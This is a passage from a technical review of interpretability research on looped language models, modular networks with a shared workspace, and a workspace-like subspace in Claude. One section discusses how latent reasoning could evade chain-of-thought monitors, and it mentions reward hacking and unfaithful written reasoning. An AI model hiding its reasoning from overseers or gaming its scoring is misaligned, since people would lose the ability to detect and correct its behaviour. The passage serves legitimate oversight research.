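The way looped models settle may explain why Huginn's readings swing so regularly from layer to layer. In most of the models studied in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, the state reaches a separate fixed point at each layer in the loop. Suppose a loop has two layers, one that halves the state and adds 3, and one that subtracts 1. Starting from 0, the state goes to 3, 2, 4, 3, 4.5, 3.5 and eventually alternates between 5 after the first layer and 4 after the second. The loop then repeats a cycle even though each layer has settled. If the fixed point at the fourth layer of Huginn's loop lies far from the directions that stand for words, vocabulary projection will give nonsense there on every pass.

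Attention settles along with the state. The paper proves that, for each layer,

‖Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ C ‖Xₜ − Xₜ₋₁‖

where P is the attention pattern on a given pass, X is the layer's input, and C depends on the layer's weights and the size of its inputs. As the input stops changing, so does the pattern. This removes one obstacle to explaining these models, because routing that depends on the state becomes constant once the state has settled.

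Whether a state settles depends largely on how the loop treats small differences. The paper separates the update into a linear part and a remainder:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e + R(xₜ, e)

Here e is the encoded prompt and R contains everything nonlinear. If we ignore R, the state converges when

ρ(A) < 1

where ρ(A), the spectral radius, is the largest magnitude among A's eigenvalues. As with the stable fixed points of small recurrent networks, the loop has to shrink any difference between two states. A loop that doesn't receive the prompt again has a radius of exactly 1 in this approximation, because A just copies the old state forward.

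The measured value was 0.48 for retrofitted Llama and 0.24 for Huginn, although the formula doesn't strictly apply to Huginn because it rescales its state inside the loop. For a more direct test, the researchers trained small looped models with at most 16 passes, replacing A with a single number they set themselves. With the number at 0.25, the model stayed stable for up to 128 passes. At 1.0, the state kept growing, and predictions got worse beyond the number of passes used in training.

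Ouro was the exception. Its 1.4-billion-parameter version never reached a fixed point, and its attention patterns were similar over the first eight passes but drifted later. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) used a looser standard, counting a word as settled if the last changes in its state were less than a quarter as large as the first ones. By this standard, 10 to 19 per cent of words settled in the 1.4-billion version and 93 to 96 per cent in the 2.6-billion version. Ouro's training used exactly four passes. Running the smaller version for six reduced its accuracy at predicting the next word of a maths problem from 60.5 to 58.0 per cent, so its loop behaves more like a fixed sequence of four stages than a process of gradual improvement.

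Settling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be easy to decode. Olszowiec and colleagues note that Ouro's states are directly readable at the end of each pass, although the Jacobian lens, a related decoder covered in the section on Claude, breaks down at the boundary between passes. They also found that in six of the eight models they studied, 76 to 89 per cent of answer words were already final after the first pass. Later passes may still be useful, because many words in an answer are easy to predict and the average may hide a few that need the whole loop.

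### An algorithm inside the loop

The clearest evidence of a step-by-step algorithm comes from a task where every intermediate step has a known answer. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave small looped transformers the connections of a 16-node ring in shuffled order, a starting node and a number of hops. The models had to name the final node. For instance, four hops from node 3 might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. Training provided no labels for the nodes in between.

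In a model that ran a four-layer block eight times, linear probes found the intermediate nodes in order, at roughly one hop per pass. A model with a larger block and only four passes completed several hops per pass. An ordinary 32-layer transformer, with eight times as many parameters, could also learn the task when trained at a lower learning rate, but the intermediate nodes became readable only in its last few layers. So the looped model had learned a different solution from the deeper network.

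Sesodia and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these states. They ran it on two questions about the same ring with different starting nodes. After a given pass, they copied the state at the answer position from one run (the donor) into the other. If the state holds the current place in the walk, the model should then finish the donor's walk. Two of three trained models gave the donor's answer every time when the state was copied after the second pass. The third model did so only when the state was copied after the sixth pass.

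This is good causal evidence that the copied state determines the answer, but not that it holds only the current node. If it held only the node, copying it into a question about a different ring should make the model continue from that node along the new ring. That happened in only one of five trained models. The state may also contain information about the ring, or about where the next connection appears in the shuffled list. The algorithm is therefore more complicated than "look up the next node and repeat", at least in most of the models.

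The study also suggests why Lu and colleagues might have missed hidden steps in Huginn. Vocabulary projection showed every hop in only one trained model for each number of passes, while probes found them in most. Lam-Muir (2026) describes a more extreme case in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*. In a small looped model that chained up to ten facts, the answer appeared abruptly, and it appeared later for longer chains, but the intermediate facts never appeared in the vocabulary projection. Training may also matter, because Huginn's training varied the number of passes at random, while Sesodia and colleagues trained each model with a fixed number and with walks of every length. Their models had at most 26 million parameters and were trained on a single artificial task, so the result shows that a loop can learn a readable algorithm but doesn't establish that Huginn has learned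 one.

### Readable reasoning as a means of oversight

Developers adopted written reasoning because it helps models solve harder problems. It also lets people, or weaker models that they trust more, read what a model is working on, which Linch (2026) calls an accidental safety benefit in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading this reasoning is one way to notice an intention to misbehave. They call this method imperfect and possibly fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Latent reasoning is a worry because a monitor can't read steps the model never writes.

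In September 2026 the same worry arose about a leading commercial model, OpenAI's Astra. *The Information* reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a name for looped designs like Huginn's, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report is true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

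Looping can make written reasoning less informative without removing it. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, prove that a looped transformer can carry out a general-purpose computation while writing down only every L-th step, where L is the number of passes per written symbol. A calculation of 1,000 steps would leave 1,000 written symbols with one pass per symbol, but only 50 with twenty passes. The proof concerns a network built by hand, and Zhou and Lu only conjecture that trained models could behave this way. If they do, the length of the written reasoning will be a poor measure of how much computation took place.

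Developments other than loops could also make models' reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had treated the lack of such control as reassuring. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased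 models.

Defenders of latent reasoning can reply that written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer, so losing it might seem to matter less. A model may reach its answer one way and write down another. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the written reasoning is the main clue.

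Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it gives an incomplete account of the computation, because a monitor only needs enough signs of trouble to justify a closer look. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that written reasoning has helped researchers catch reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task, even though such reasoning isn't always faithful. The exchanges by Zhang and colleagues also show that written steps can strongly influence the answer. The steps may still be unfaithful, but a model can't always write arbitrary steps without affecting what it does next.

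Decoding hidden states might one day replace reading written reasoning, and the results for Coconut and CODI are a reason to try. But those models are small and learned their hidden steps from solutions written for people, and the decoded steps are mostly single numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same methods may fail on models that learn to reason in hidden states during their original training, as Huginn and Ouro did. Groups of models pose the same problem, because agents can pass their key-value caches to one another without writing any text. To test whether decoding is good enough for oversight, researchers could plant misbehaviour in a looped model that also writes out its reasoning, give one monitor the text and another the decoded states, and count how many cases each catches.

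## Modules that communicate through a workspace, and which of them computes

Finding the number 30 in one of Coconut's hidden states shows what the state contains but not how later steps use it. Messages between modules raise the same problem. If a message contains a person's name, the receiver may need the name for its own calculation, or the name may be left over from a calculation the sender has already finished. Networks with a workspace are well suited to telling these cases apart, because their modules communicate through one shared channel whose location the designer chooses.

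### From a theory of consciousness to a network design

Global workspace theory began in the 1980s as a psychological theory of conscious thought, as Baars, Geld and Kozma recount in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (2021). In the neuroscientist Dehaene's (2026) summary, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, for example on faces or spatial orientation. At any moment only one coalition of processors sends its output to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the others. People who are counting basketball passes in a video may fail to notice a gorilla walking through it, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains that the sight of the gorilla loses the competition for the workspace. The evidence from brains is mixed. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues recorded brain activity in 256 people and generally did not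 find the burst of frontal activity that the theory's neuronal version predicts when a picture disappears (*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2025).

Network designers can borrow the arrangement whether or not the theory is true of brains. Goyal and Bengio, for instance, want networks to divide their knowledge into small pieces that they can recombine for unfamiliar tasks. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) describes an early design of this kind, which has no workspace. Its recurrent modules, each with its own weights, compete at every step to read the input. Each module scores the input and a row of zeros, which always gets 0, and softmax turns the two scores into weights. If three modules score the input 2, 0.5 and −1, they give it weights of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.27. If two modules can be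 active at once, the first two read the input and update their states, and the third keeps its state unchanged. The active modules then use attention to read from all the modules, including the inactive ones.

In one task, the network had to read a short sequence of characters, wait through a series of blanks, and then reproduce the sequence. After training with 50 blanks, it still made essentially no errors with 200, while an ordinary LSTM's errors rose sharply. A different set of modules was active during the blanks. Removing communication between modules hurt performance, so the messages matter, but the experiment doesn't show what the receivers do with them.

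Two years later, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced the direct exchange between modules with a workspace made of a few slots. Every step has a write and a read:

M ← softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d ) V

hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ vⱼ

In the write, M holds the slots, one per row. The queries Q come from the slots' current contents, and the keys K and values V come from the modules' states. In the read, module i adds to its state hᵢ a mixture of the slots' values vⱼ, with attention weights sᵢⱼ. (The paper also puts gates on the write.)

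The paper's example is a car in which an alert about a child on the street has to override routine driving. If, for instance, the modules for alerts, lane-keeping and the radio get write scores of 2, 1 and 0 after scaling, then under soft competition they contribute 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the slot's new content. If only the top two may write, the shares are 73, 27 and 0 per cent. All three modules can then read the slot, so the lane-keeping and radio modules can both respond to the alert.

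A workspace reduces the number of connections an analyst has to examine. Ten modules that all send to one another have 90 connections per round, but with a workspace they need only ten writes and ten reads. However, a slot holds a blend of what the modules wrote, so its content doesn't show which sender a receiver responded to.

Goyal and colleagues judged the workspace mainly by performance. In a task that involved predicting how balls bounce, they varied the number of slots and measured how well the network distinguished the balls, with 1 as a perfect score.

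| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.080 |

Ten slots did much worse than five, which supports the idea that limited capacity helps, at least on this task. Other gains were small. In tracking a hidden object in videos, the workspace raised accuracy from 70.8 to 71.3 per cent, which is about the size of the uncertainty. In a network that generates rows of handwritten digits, the modules divided the picture more clearly, with one active on parts of the digits and two on the background. This shows when each module is active, but an active module could contribute nothing that another module uses.

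Modules built into a network may not specialise. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) compared about 20,000 models and found that modules trained together from the final answers alone specialised poorly and missed much of the benefit of an ideal division of work. Researchers can therefore infer little from the layout about what each module does, and have to test this in the trained network.

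### Where is the football?

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) designed such a test and a small language model, AFGW (6.9 million parameters), to try it on. Each input describes four objects, four people and four locations in sentences such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room". Some questions need one fact, and others, such as "Where is the football?", need two.

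AFGW has four recurrent modules. The holder module can read only the sentences about who holds what, and the location module can read only those about who is where. The other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. The design also fixes which module answers each type of question. The location module answers questions about the football, so He and Wu call it the receiver and the holder module the source. The network learns everything else, including what the modules send, from training on the final answers.

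The model computes each word of its answer in four rounds, numbered 0 to 3. In each round r, a module e with a memory looks something up, updates its private state and writes a message:

qₑ(r) = Qₑ( hₑ(r), b(r), u )

b(r+1) = Σₑ πₑ(r) pₑ(r)

q is the module's query to its own memory, h is its private state, b is the current broadcast, and u represents the question and the answer so far. The workspace mixes the messages p using weights π, which also include an option to send nothing. Every module receives this mixture in the next round, and it can change what the module looks up. The message from round 2 is the last that matters, because it shapes the final lookup in round 3 and nothing reads the message written after that.

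Two restrictions make the model easier to analyse. The memories are split, so neither reader can answer the football question alone. The output layer has no direct access to the workspace, so a message can affect the answer only through the receiver.

The network could still answer in two ways. The source might send "Jeff", and the receiver would look up Jeff's location. He and Wu call this recombination, because the receiver combines the message with its own information. Or the message might already contain "room", and the receiver would just forward it, which they call relay. In AFGW the source has no direct access to the locations, but the location module also writes to the workspace and could have sent them in an earlier round.

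Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two, because both give the right answer, and neither does ablation, because both fail without the channel. Activation patching usually doesn't either, because an analyst would normally take the replacement message from an input, called the donor, that differs from the original only in who holds the football. Suppose Bill holds it in the donor and Jeff holds it in the original, and Bill is in the hospital in both. If the source computes the whole answer, the replacement message is "hospital". If the source sends only "Bill", the receiver looks up Bill and also gets "hospital".

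He and Wu's solution is to change the locations as well.

| Facts used | Holder of the football | That person's location |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | Jeff | Room |
| Donor input | Bill | Kitchen |
| Donor's holder, original locations | Bill | Hospital |

They run the model on the original input but replace the source's round-2 message with the one it wrote on the donor input. If the receiver ignores the message, the answer stays "room". If the receiver relays an answer from the message, the model outputs "kitchen". If the receiver combines the message with its own memory, the model outputs "hospital", which is wrong for both inputs. This swap is an interchange intervention, the kind used to test causal abstraction, on inputs where the rival descriptions predict different outputs. The same kind of test is needed to choose among Méloux and colleagues' many explanations of XOR.

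To check the test, He and Wu built four small networks whose layouts force either relay or recombination. All four answered every question and relied on their channel. The test identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

### Four tests of the trained model

The main results come from four AFGW models, which answered 98 per cent of two-fact questions and 99 per cent of one-fact questions on new worlds.

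With the workspace switched off, accuracy on one-fact questions fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, while accuracy on two-fact questions fell by 69 to 78 points. That left two-fact accuracy at 21 to 27 per cent, about what random guessing among four answers would give. He and Wu prove that without the workspace, an answer can depend only on the question and the receiver's own records. The best possible guesser using only these would score 46 to 53 per cent, because some answers are likelier than others. They take the shortfall as a sign that the models learned to depend on the workspace more than the design requires. A simpler reading is that the workspace was always on when the models trained on two-fact questions, so nothing in training rewarded guessing without it.

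Swapping the message produced the recombined answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the swap. The donor's answer appeared in 1.0 per cent and the original answer in 0.7 per cent. Swapping the message that nothing reads changed no outputs, as expected. The content that affects the answer seems to be mostly words. Part of each message is a weighted sum of word vectors that the source retrieved from its memory. Swapping only that part gave the recombined answer in 1,741 cases, compared with 41 when only the remainder was swapped.

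The third test examines how the message affects the receiver. The message can influence the receiver's answer through the queries in the final lookup, or it can enter the receiver's private state directly. He and Wu separated these two routes by changing the broadcast and the queries independently.

| Broadcast in round 3 | Receiver's queries in round 3 | Recombined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.4% |
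| Swapped | Swapped | 97.2% |
| Swapped | Original | 0.4% |
| Original | Swapped | 97.2% |

Restoring the original queries brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, although the swapped message was still in the broadcast. Installing only the changed queries reproduced the swap's output in 2,047 cases, although the receiver never got the swapped message. Both tests are necessary because, if the effect required both the swapped message and the changed queries, restoring the original queries would still remove it and seem to show that the queries explain everything, but installing the changed queries alone would not produce it.

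The queries also specify a person, rather than just disturbing the lookup. The swap raised the weight on Bill's record from about 0.01 to between 0.52 and 0.63. In a second donor run, a third person, Cara, was given the football. Installing the queries from that run produced Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, up from 2. Random changes of the same size to the queries left at least 93 per cent of the swap's effect in place.

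In the theory, a broadcast serves many processors at once. For the fourth test, He and Wu trained two models in which one source serves three receivers, which store people's locations, colours and access rights. Swapping one message made all three receivers give their own recombined answers in 84 per cent of 1,024 cases, compared with 3 per cent without the swap. The models got all three answers right in only 85 per cent of cases to begin with, so 84 per cent is about the highest score possible.

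Together these results explain much more than the memory log of a differentiable neural computer, which records which row a key matched but not what produced the key. In AFGW, the message changes the key, which changes the answer. Competition for the workspace matters less. In models with the weights π fixed at one fifth each, the receivers still recombined. Swapping one message worked a little less often than with learned weights, but swapping the source's first three messages worked just as well. Competition therefore mainly concentrates the content in one message, which makes it easier for an analyst to find.

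### Two models that differ only in their training data

AFGW's split memories favour recombination, so He and Wu also tested designs in which one module could do the whole task alone. In eight models, either the source or the receiver could read both kinds of sentence. All eight still recombined in 97 per cent of cases.

They then trained two more models in which the source could read everything. For one, they scrambled the receiver's records during training, so that only the source could work out the answer. For the other, the control, they left the records intact. Both models then answered questions with correct records. The counts below are out of 512. The ordinary swap used a separate set of questions, on which both models were also almost perfect.

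| Test | Scrambled records in training | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 511 | 512 |
| Correct answers with the workspace off | 45 | 121 |
| Ordinary swap gives the donor's answer | 512 | 512 |
| Swap with three possible answers gives the donor's answer | 511 | 0 |
| Swap with three possible answers gives the recombined answer | 0 | 512 |

The two models look much the same on the first three measures, but the last two measures show that the source computes the answer in the first model and the receiver computes it in the control. He and Wu confirmed this by changing the modules' records directly. The first model's answers followed the source's copy in 1,168 of 1,171 cases, and the control's followed the receiver's copy in all 1,171.

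Scrambling the receiver's records in only a quarter of the two-fact training examples was enough to produce a relay, with four models giving the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's modules changed roles between Sudoku and mazes, but here the roles changed even though the task and test questions stayed the same. An account of which module computes therefore applies to one trained network, and a diagram of the architecture can't replace it. Limiting the modules to discrete symbols would not show which one computes either, since a symbol could stand for the hospital as easily as for Bill.

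### A channel that the modules ignore

In another model, He and Wu let one module read all the sentences and let the output layer read the workspace. The four modules still competed to write to the workspace, which still broadcast its contents to every module. Two such models, trained on short stories about people who move around and pick things up, answered every test question correctly.

Neither used the broadcast to reason. Removing the broadcast, or replacing it with the one from another question, changed none of 2,048 outputs. The only module with a memory looked up the holder, kept the result in its private state, and then looked up the location. Franke and colleagues found a similar bypass in differentiable neural computers, some of which hardly used their external memory.

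The modules used the workspace mainly to leave results for the output layer. When He and Wu removed it for both the modules and the output layer, the models lost a quarter of their answers, and removing it for the output layer alone accounted for most of that loss. An analyst who ran only the first test could easily take the loss as evidence that the modules communicate through the workspace.

### A second route that hides the first

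Ablation can also miss a channel that a network does use. He and Wu trained two models with an added direct connection between AFGW's two readers, and switched the workspace off for half of the training examples so that the models learned to work without it. These models were less accurate than the main ones, with 364 and 363 correct answers out of 512.

| Change | Correct answers, first model | Correct answers, second model |
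|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Workspace content taken from another input | 268 | 279 |
| Direct connection's content taken from another input | 240 | 304 |
| Both taken from another input | 109 | 124 |

The models use the workspace when it has content and can rely on the direct connection when it is empty. Swapping one message through the workspace changed 76 and 134 outputs to the recombined answer, while random changes of the same size did so for only 3 and 2. Setting the workspace to zero lost only 22 and 6 answers, so that test alone understates how much the models use it. Replacing the content does more damage than removing it, presumably because training included empty workspaces but never ones with the wrong content.

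In this design, the query test shows where the receiver uses the content but not which route brought it. Restoring the receiver's queries also undid swaps made through the direct connection, because content from both routes ends up in the same lookup. To measure each route's share, He and Wu had to swap content in each route separately, and the effects were roughly additive.

The network also needed an incentive to learn the second route. In a version where the direct connection started at zero and the workspace was always available, training left the connection unused. The presence of a direct connection, like the presence of a workspace, therefore does not show that the network uses it.

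### From AFGW to larger models

AFGW's results hold under moderate changes. Without retraining, the main models correctly answered 95 per cent of two-fact questions in worlds with twice as many people, objects and locations, and swaps had the same effect there. He and Wu also trained two small models with a slotted workspace like that of Goyal and colleagues. These models spread the content over several rounds, so swapping a single message gave the recombined answer in fewer than half of the cases. Swapping the first three messages together gave it in 432 and 416 of 512 cases, as often as the models' accuracy allowed. An analyst who tested only one message would have underestimated how much the receivers rely on the source.

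He and Wu took the much larger step of trying it with a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model first answered a question about who owns something by writing a name. The next turn listed people's locker codes and asked for the code of the person just named. The researchers replaced the layer-4 hidden state at the name with the state from a conversation where the model had named someone else. As in the football example, the original code, the donor's code and the recombined code were all different.

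The swap raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Another 11 outputs matched the donor's code, up from 5. The researchers then restored or installed attention patterns, rather than a module's queries, at the answer position in layers 20 to 27. Both interventions had the predicted effect in 70 of the 72 cases where the swap had changed the output, but random patterns that differed by the same amount did so in only 2. This suggests that in most of the cases it affected, the swapped name changed which part of the list the model attended to.

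The swap changed nothing in the other 56 cases. The model probably had other ways to find the owner, because replacing the name's keys and values with averages lowered the number of correct answers only from 100 to 69. The name was also an unusually convenient message to test. Unlike most intermediate results in a language model, it was a visible word at a known position, and the task required the model to look it up in a list.

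The negative results from a model with 6.9 million parameters carry over well to large models. One working network whose channel is necessary but only relays answers is enough to show that necessity doesn't prove recombination, whatever the network's size. The positive result is about AFGW and its close relatives. It shows that training can produce modules that direct one another's lookups, but a larger model may relay, recombine or do both, depending on the question.

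To apply the test elsewhere, researchers need a message they can locate, a known place where the receiver reads it, and inputs for which the three possible answers differ. Only the proof about what a network can do without its workspace requires that no other route exist. Systems of agents often meet the first requirement, because the agents pass recorded messages that researchers can swap for mismatched ones. Networks with an added workspace may meet it too, and *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* mentions a 2026 project that built one into pretrained language models. That requirement is harder to meet when researchers discover the workspace after training, as with the one reported in Claude. He and Wu warn that such a workspace shares its hidden states with all the model's other computation, which may leave redundant routes open.

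## The workspace found inside Claude

He and Wu could test their workspace directly because they had built it and knew where it was. Nobody designed a workspace for Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, but Claude's layers share a channel. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace that training might have produced inside Claude.

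### One shared vector for each word

The running sum that passes from layer to layer in a transformer is a separate vector for each token, and researchers call it the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it:

h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector for token t when it reaches layer ℓ. The term a is what attention brings in from this token and earlier ones, and m is what the MLP, a small network inside the layer, computes for this token alone. At the first layer, the vector holds little more than the token's identity.

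Layers can use this vector to pass information. If layer 20 adds a vector that stands for "spider", layer 50 can read it without a direct connection between the two layers. Attention can also copy it to later tokens for later layers to use. No information travels back to an earlier layer or token.

In global workspace theory, only a small selection of information reaches the workspace. The residual stream carries everything the layers pass on, including grammar and formatting, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for a privileged part of the stream. They started from the theory's claim that people can put the contents of the workspace into words.

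### The Jacobian lens

Vocabulary projection reads an intermediate vector as if it were already in the final layer's format. Suppose a middle layer writes "spider" as (0, 1), and later layers turn this into (1, 0), the direction that the output step reads as "spider". Projection will misread (0, 1) unless something first swaps the two numbers. The Jacobian lens estimates this kind of correction for each layer:

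J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm( J_ℓ h ) )

The derivative is a matrix describing how a tiny change in the vector at layer ℓ would change the final vector of the same token or a later one (t′ ≥ t). E is an average over tokens in 1,000 samples of text, and W_U holds the output vectors of the whole vocabulary. Vocabulary projection is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the vector unchanged.

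Averaging across texts separates what a vector stands for from how it is used in one text. Suppose adding a vector raises the score of "Mars" by 1 in each of ten texts. It also raises the score of "red" by 3 in the one text about the planet's colour, but doesn't change it in the other nine. In that text alone, the vector seems to mean "red", but on average it raises "Mars" by 1 and "red" by only 0.3. Wang and Reid used the same kind of average to read Mamba's state.

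Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with vocabulary projection on six kinds of prompt that require an unstated intermediate concept. The lens ranked the concept higher on all six, but only slightly higher for multi-step factual prompts and word association. Anthropic published responses from outside experts it had invited to comment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out that most of the measured advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens. Versions of the lens that count only the current token do little better than projection.

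Each token in the vocabulary has one lens vector per layer. There are more of these vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of them can reproduce any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of states that combine only a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. For example, in a plane with three lens vectors and a limit of one vector per state, the J-space would be three rays. The J-space component of a state is the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the rest of the state.

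The researchers test whether Claude uses a concept by swapping its coordinate with another concept's. If a state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. Lens readings were mostly noise before layer 38, and after about layer 92 they mainly gave the next token.

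### Reports and hidden reasoning

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before Claude answered with it. Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". In a second test, they told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the lens vector for "lightning" while it read the question. Claude then reported a thought about lightning. Some effect like this is almost guaranteed, because the lens picks out directions that make Claude more likely to say particular words.

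Questions with an unstated intermediate step are a better test. Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires identifying the animal as a spider. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector just contains some of the vector for "8", because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

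These results don't show that the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. To compare the two, the researchers built vectors for concepts without using the lens, split each into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

| Part swapped | Naming a chosen item: new item among top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
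| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component made up only 6–7 per cent of a concept vector's variance in the first test and about 10–15 per cent in the second, yet it had far more effect than the remainder. In the first test, the researchers rescaled both parts to the same size, which favours the smaller one. However, when they injected concepts instead of swapping them, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. Gurnee and colleagues take the last row to mean that the remainder acts through the J-space. But holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept there, which could override a weaker effect that the remainder has independently.

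An arithmetic example comes close to He and Wu's relay test. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. If later layers had only forwarded the number, both swaps would have favoured the same answer, so those layers must have calculated with it. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70 (21 × 3 + 7). But swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space. This is good evidence of recombination, though it comes from a single calculation.

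### One concept for many uses

A workspace should let many processes use the same content. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude prompts about France and swapped "France" for "China" in the same way each time. The answers changed to China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that if Claude had kept a separate copy of the country for each question, the swap would have changed at most one answer.

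Across countries, months, animals and numbers, with four questions for each, 76 of 192 swaps at normal strength put the right new answer first. Country swaps were the most successful by far, working in 42 of 48 cases, while no number swaps worked. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words. The experiment therefore supports a shared representation for countries but not for every kind of concept.

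### Control on request

To test deliberate control, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. "Orange" appeared in the lens as Claude copied the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". Neither the fruit nor the numbers appeared in the copied text.

Just mentioning the fruit or the sum in the prompt had nearly the same effect as telling Claude to focus on it, so these examples are weak evidence of control. Telling Claude not to think about the concept hardly reduced its presence, but calling it irrelevant to the task reduced it well below the level that a mention alone produced.

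In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters. The imagined property usually became several standard deviations stronger in the J-space. A probe for the same property outside the J-space moved by at most about one standard deviation, compared with three to six when the text really had the property. The instructions therefore mainly changed the J-space, while Claude's other processing still represented the text as it was.

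### What works without the J-space

In global workspace theory, practised routines can run without the workspace. Claude counts the characters in a line so that it can break lines at the right width. When Claude continued the text of eleven passages, the lens showed almost no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed an answer of 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the same swap changed the answer from F to S. Claude used the count in all three tasks, but the count entered the J-space only when Claude had to answer a question about it.

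A concept can also be in the J-space without affecting the task. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. "Spanish" also appeared in the lens when Claude was continuing the passage, but the swap didn't stop it from writing fluent Spanish. The swap changed only the question's tokens, so Claude could still have taken the language from the passage itself. Even so, a lens reading, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model is using the concept for the current task.

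Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At every token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten strongest lens vectors, except those for words Claude was about to write. At the strongest setting, Claude did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification, judgements of grammar and finding answers in a passage. Its scores on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

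Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks Claude could still do well as mostly automatic. But most of those tasks also let Claude choose from a few options or copy from a passage, while most of the tasks it did worse on required it to produce something new. Claude did worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, even though the researchers count one-step recall as automatic. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

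### Many readers and writers

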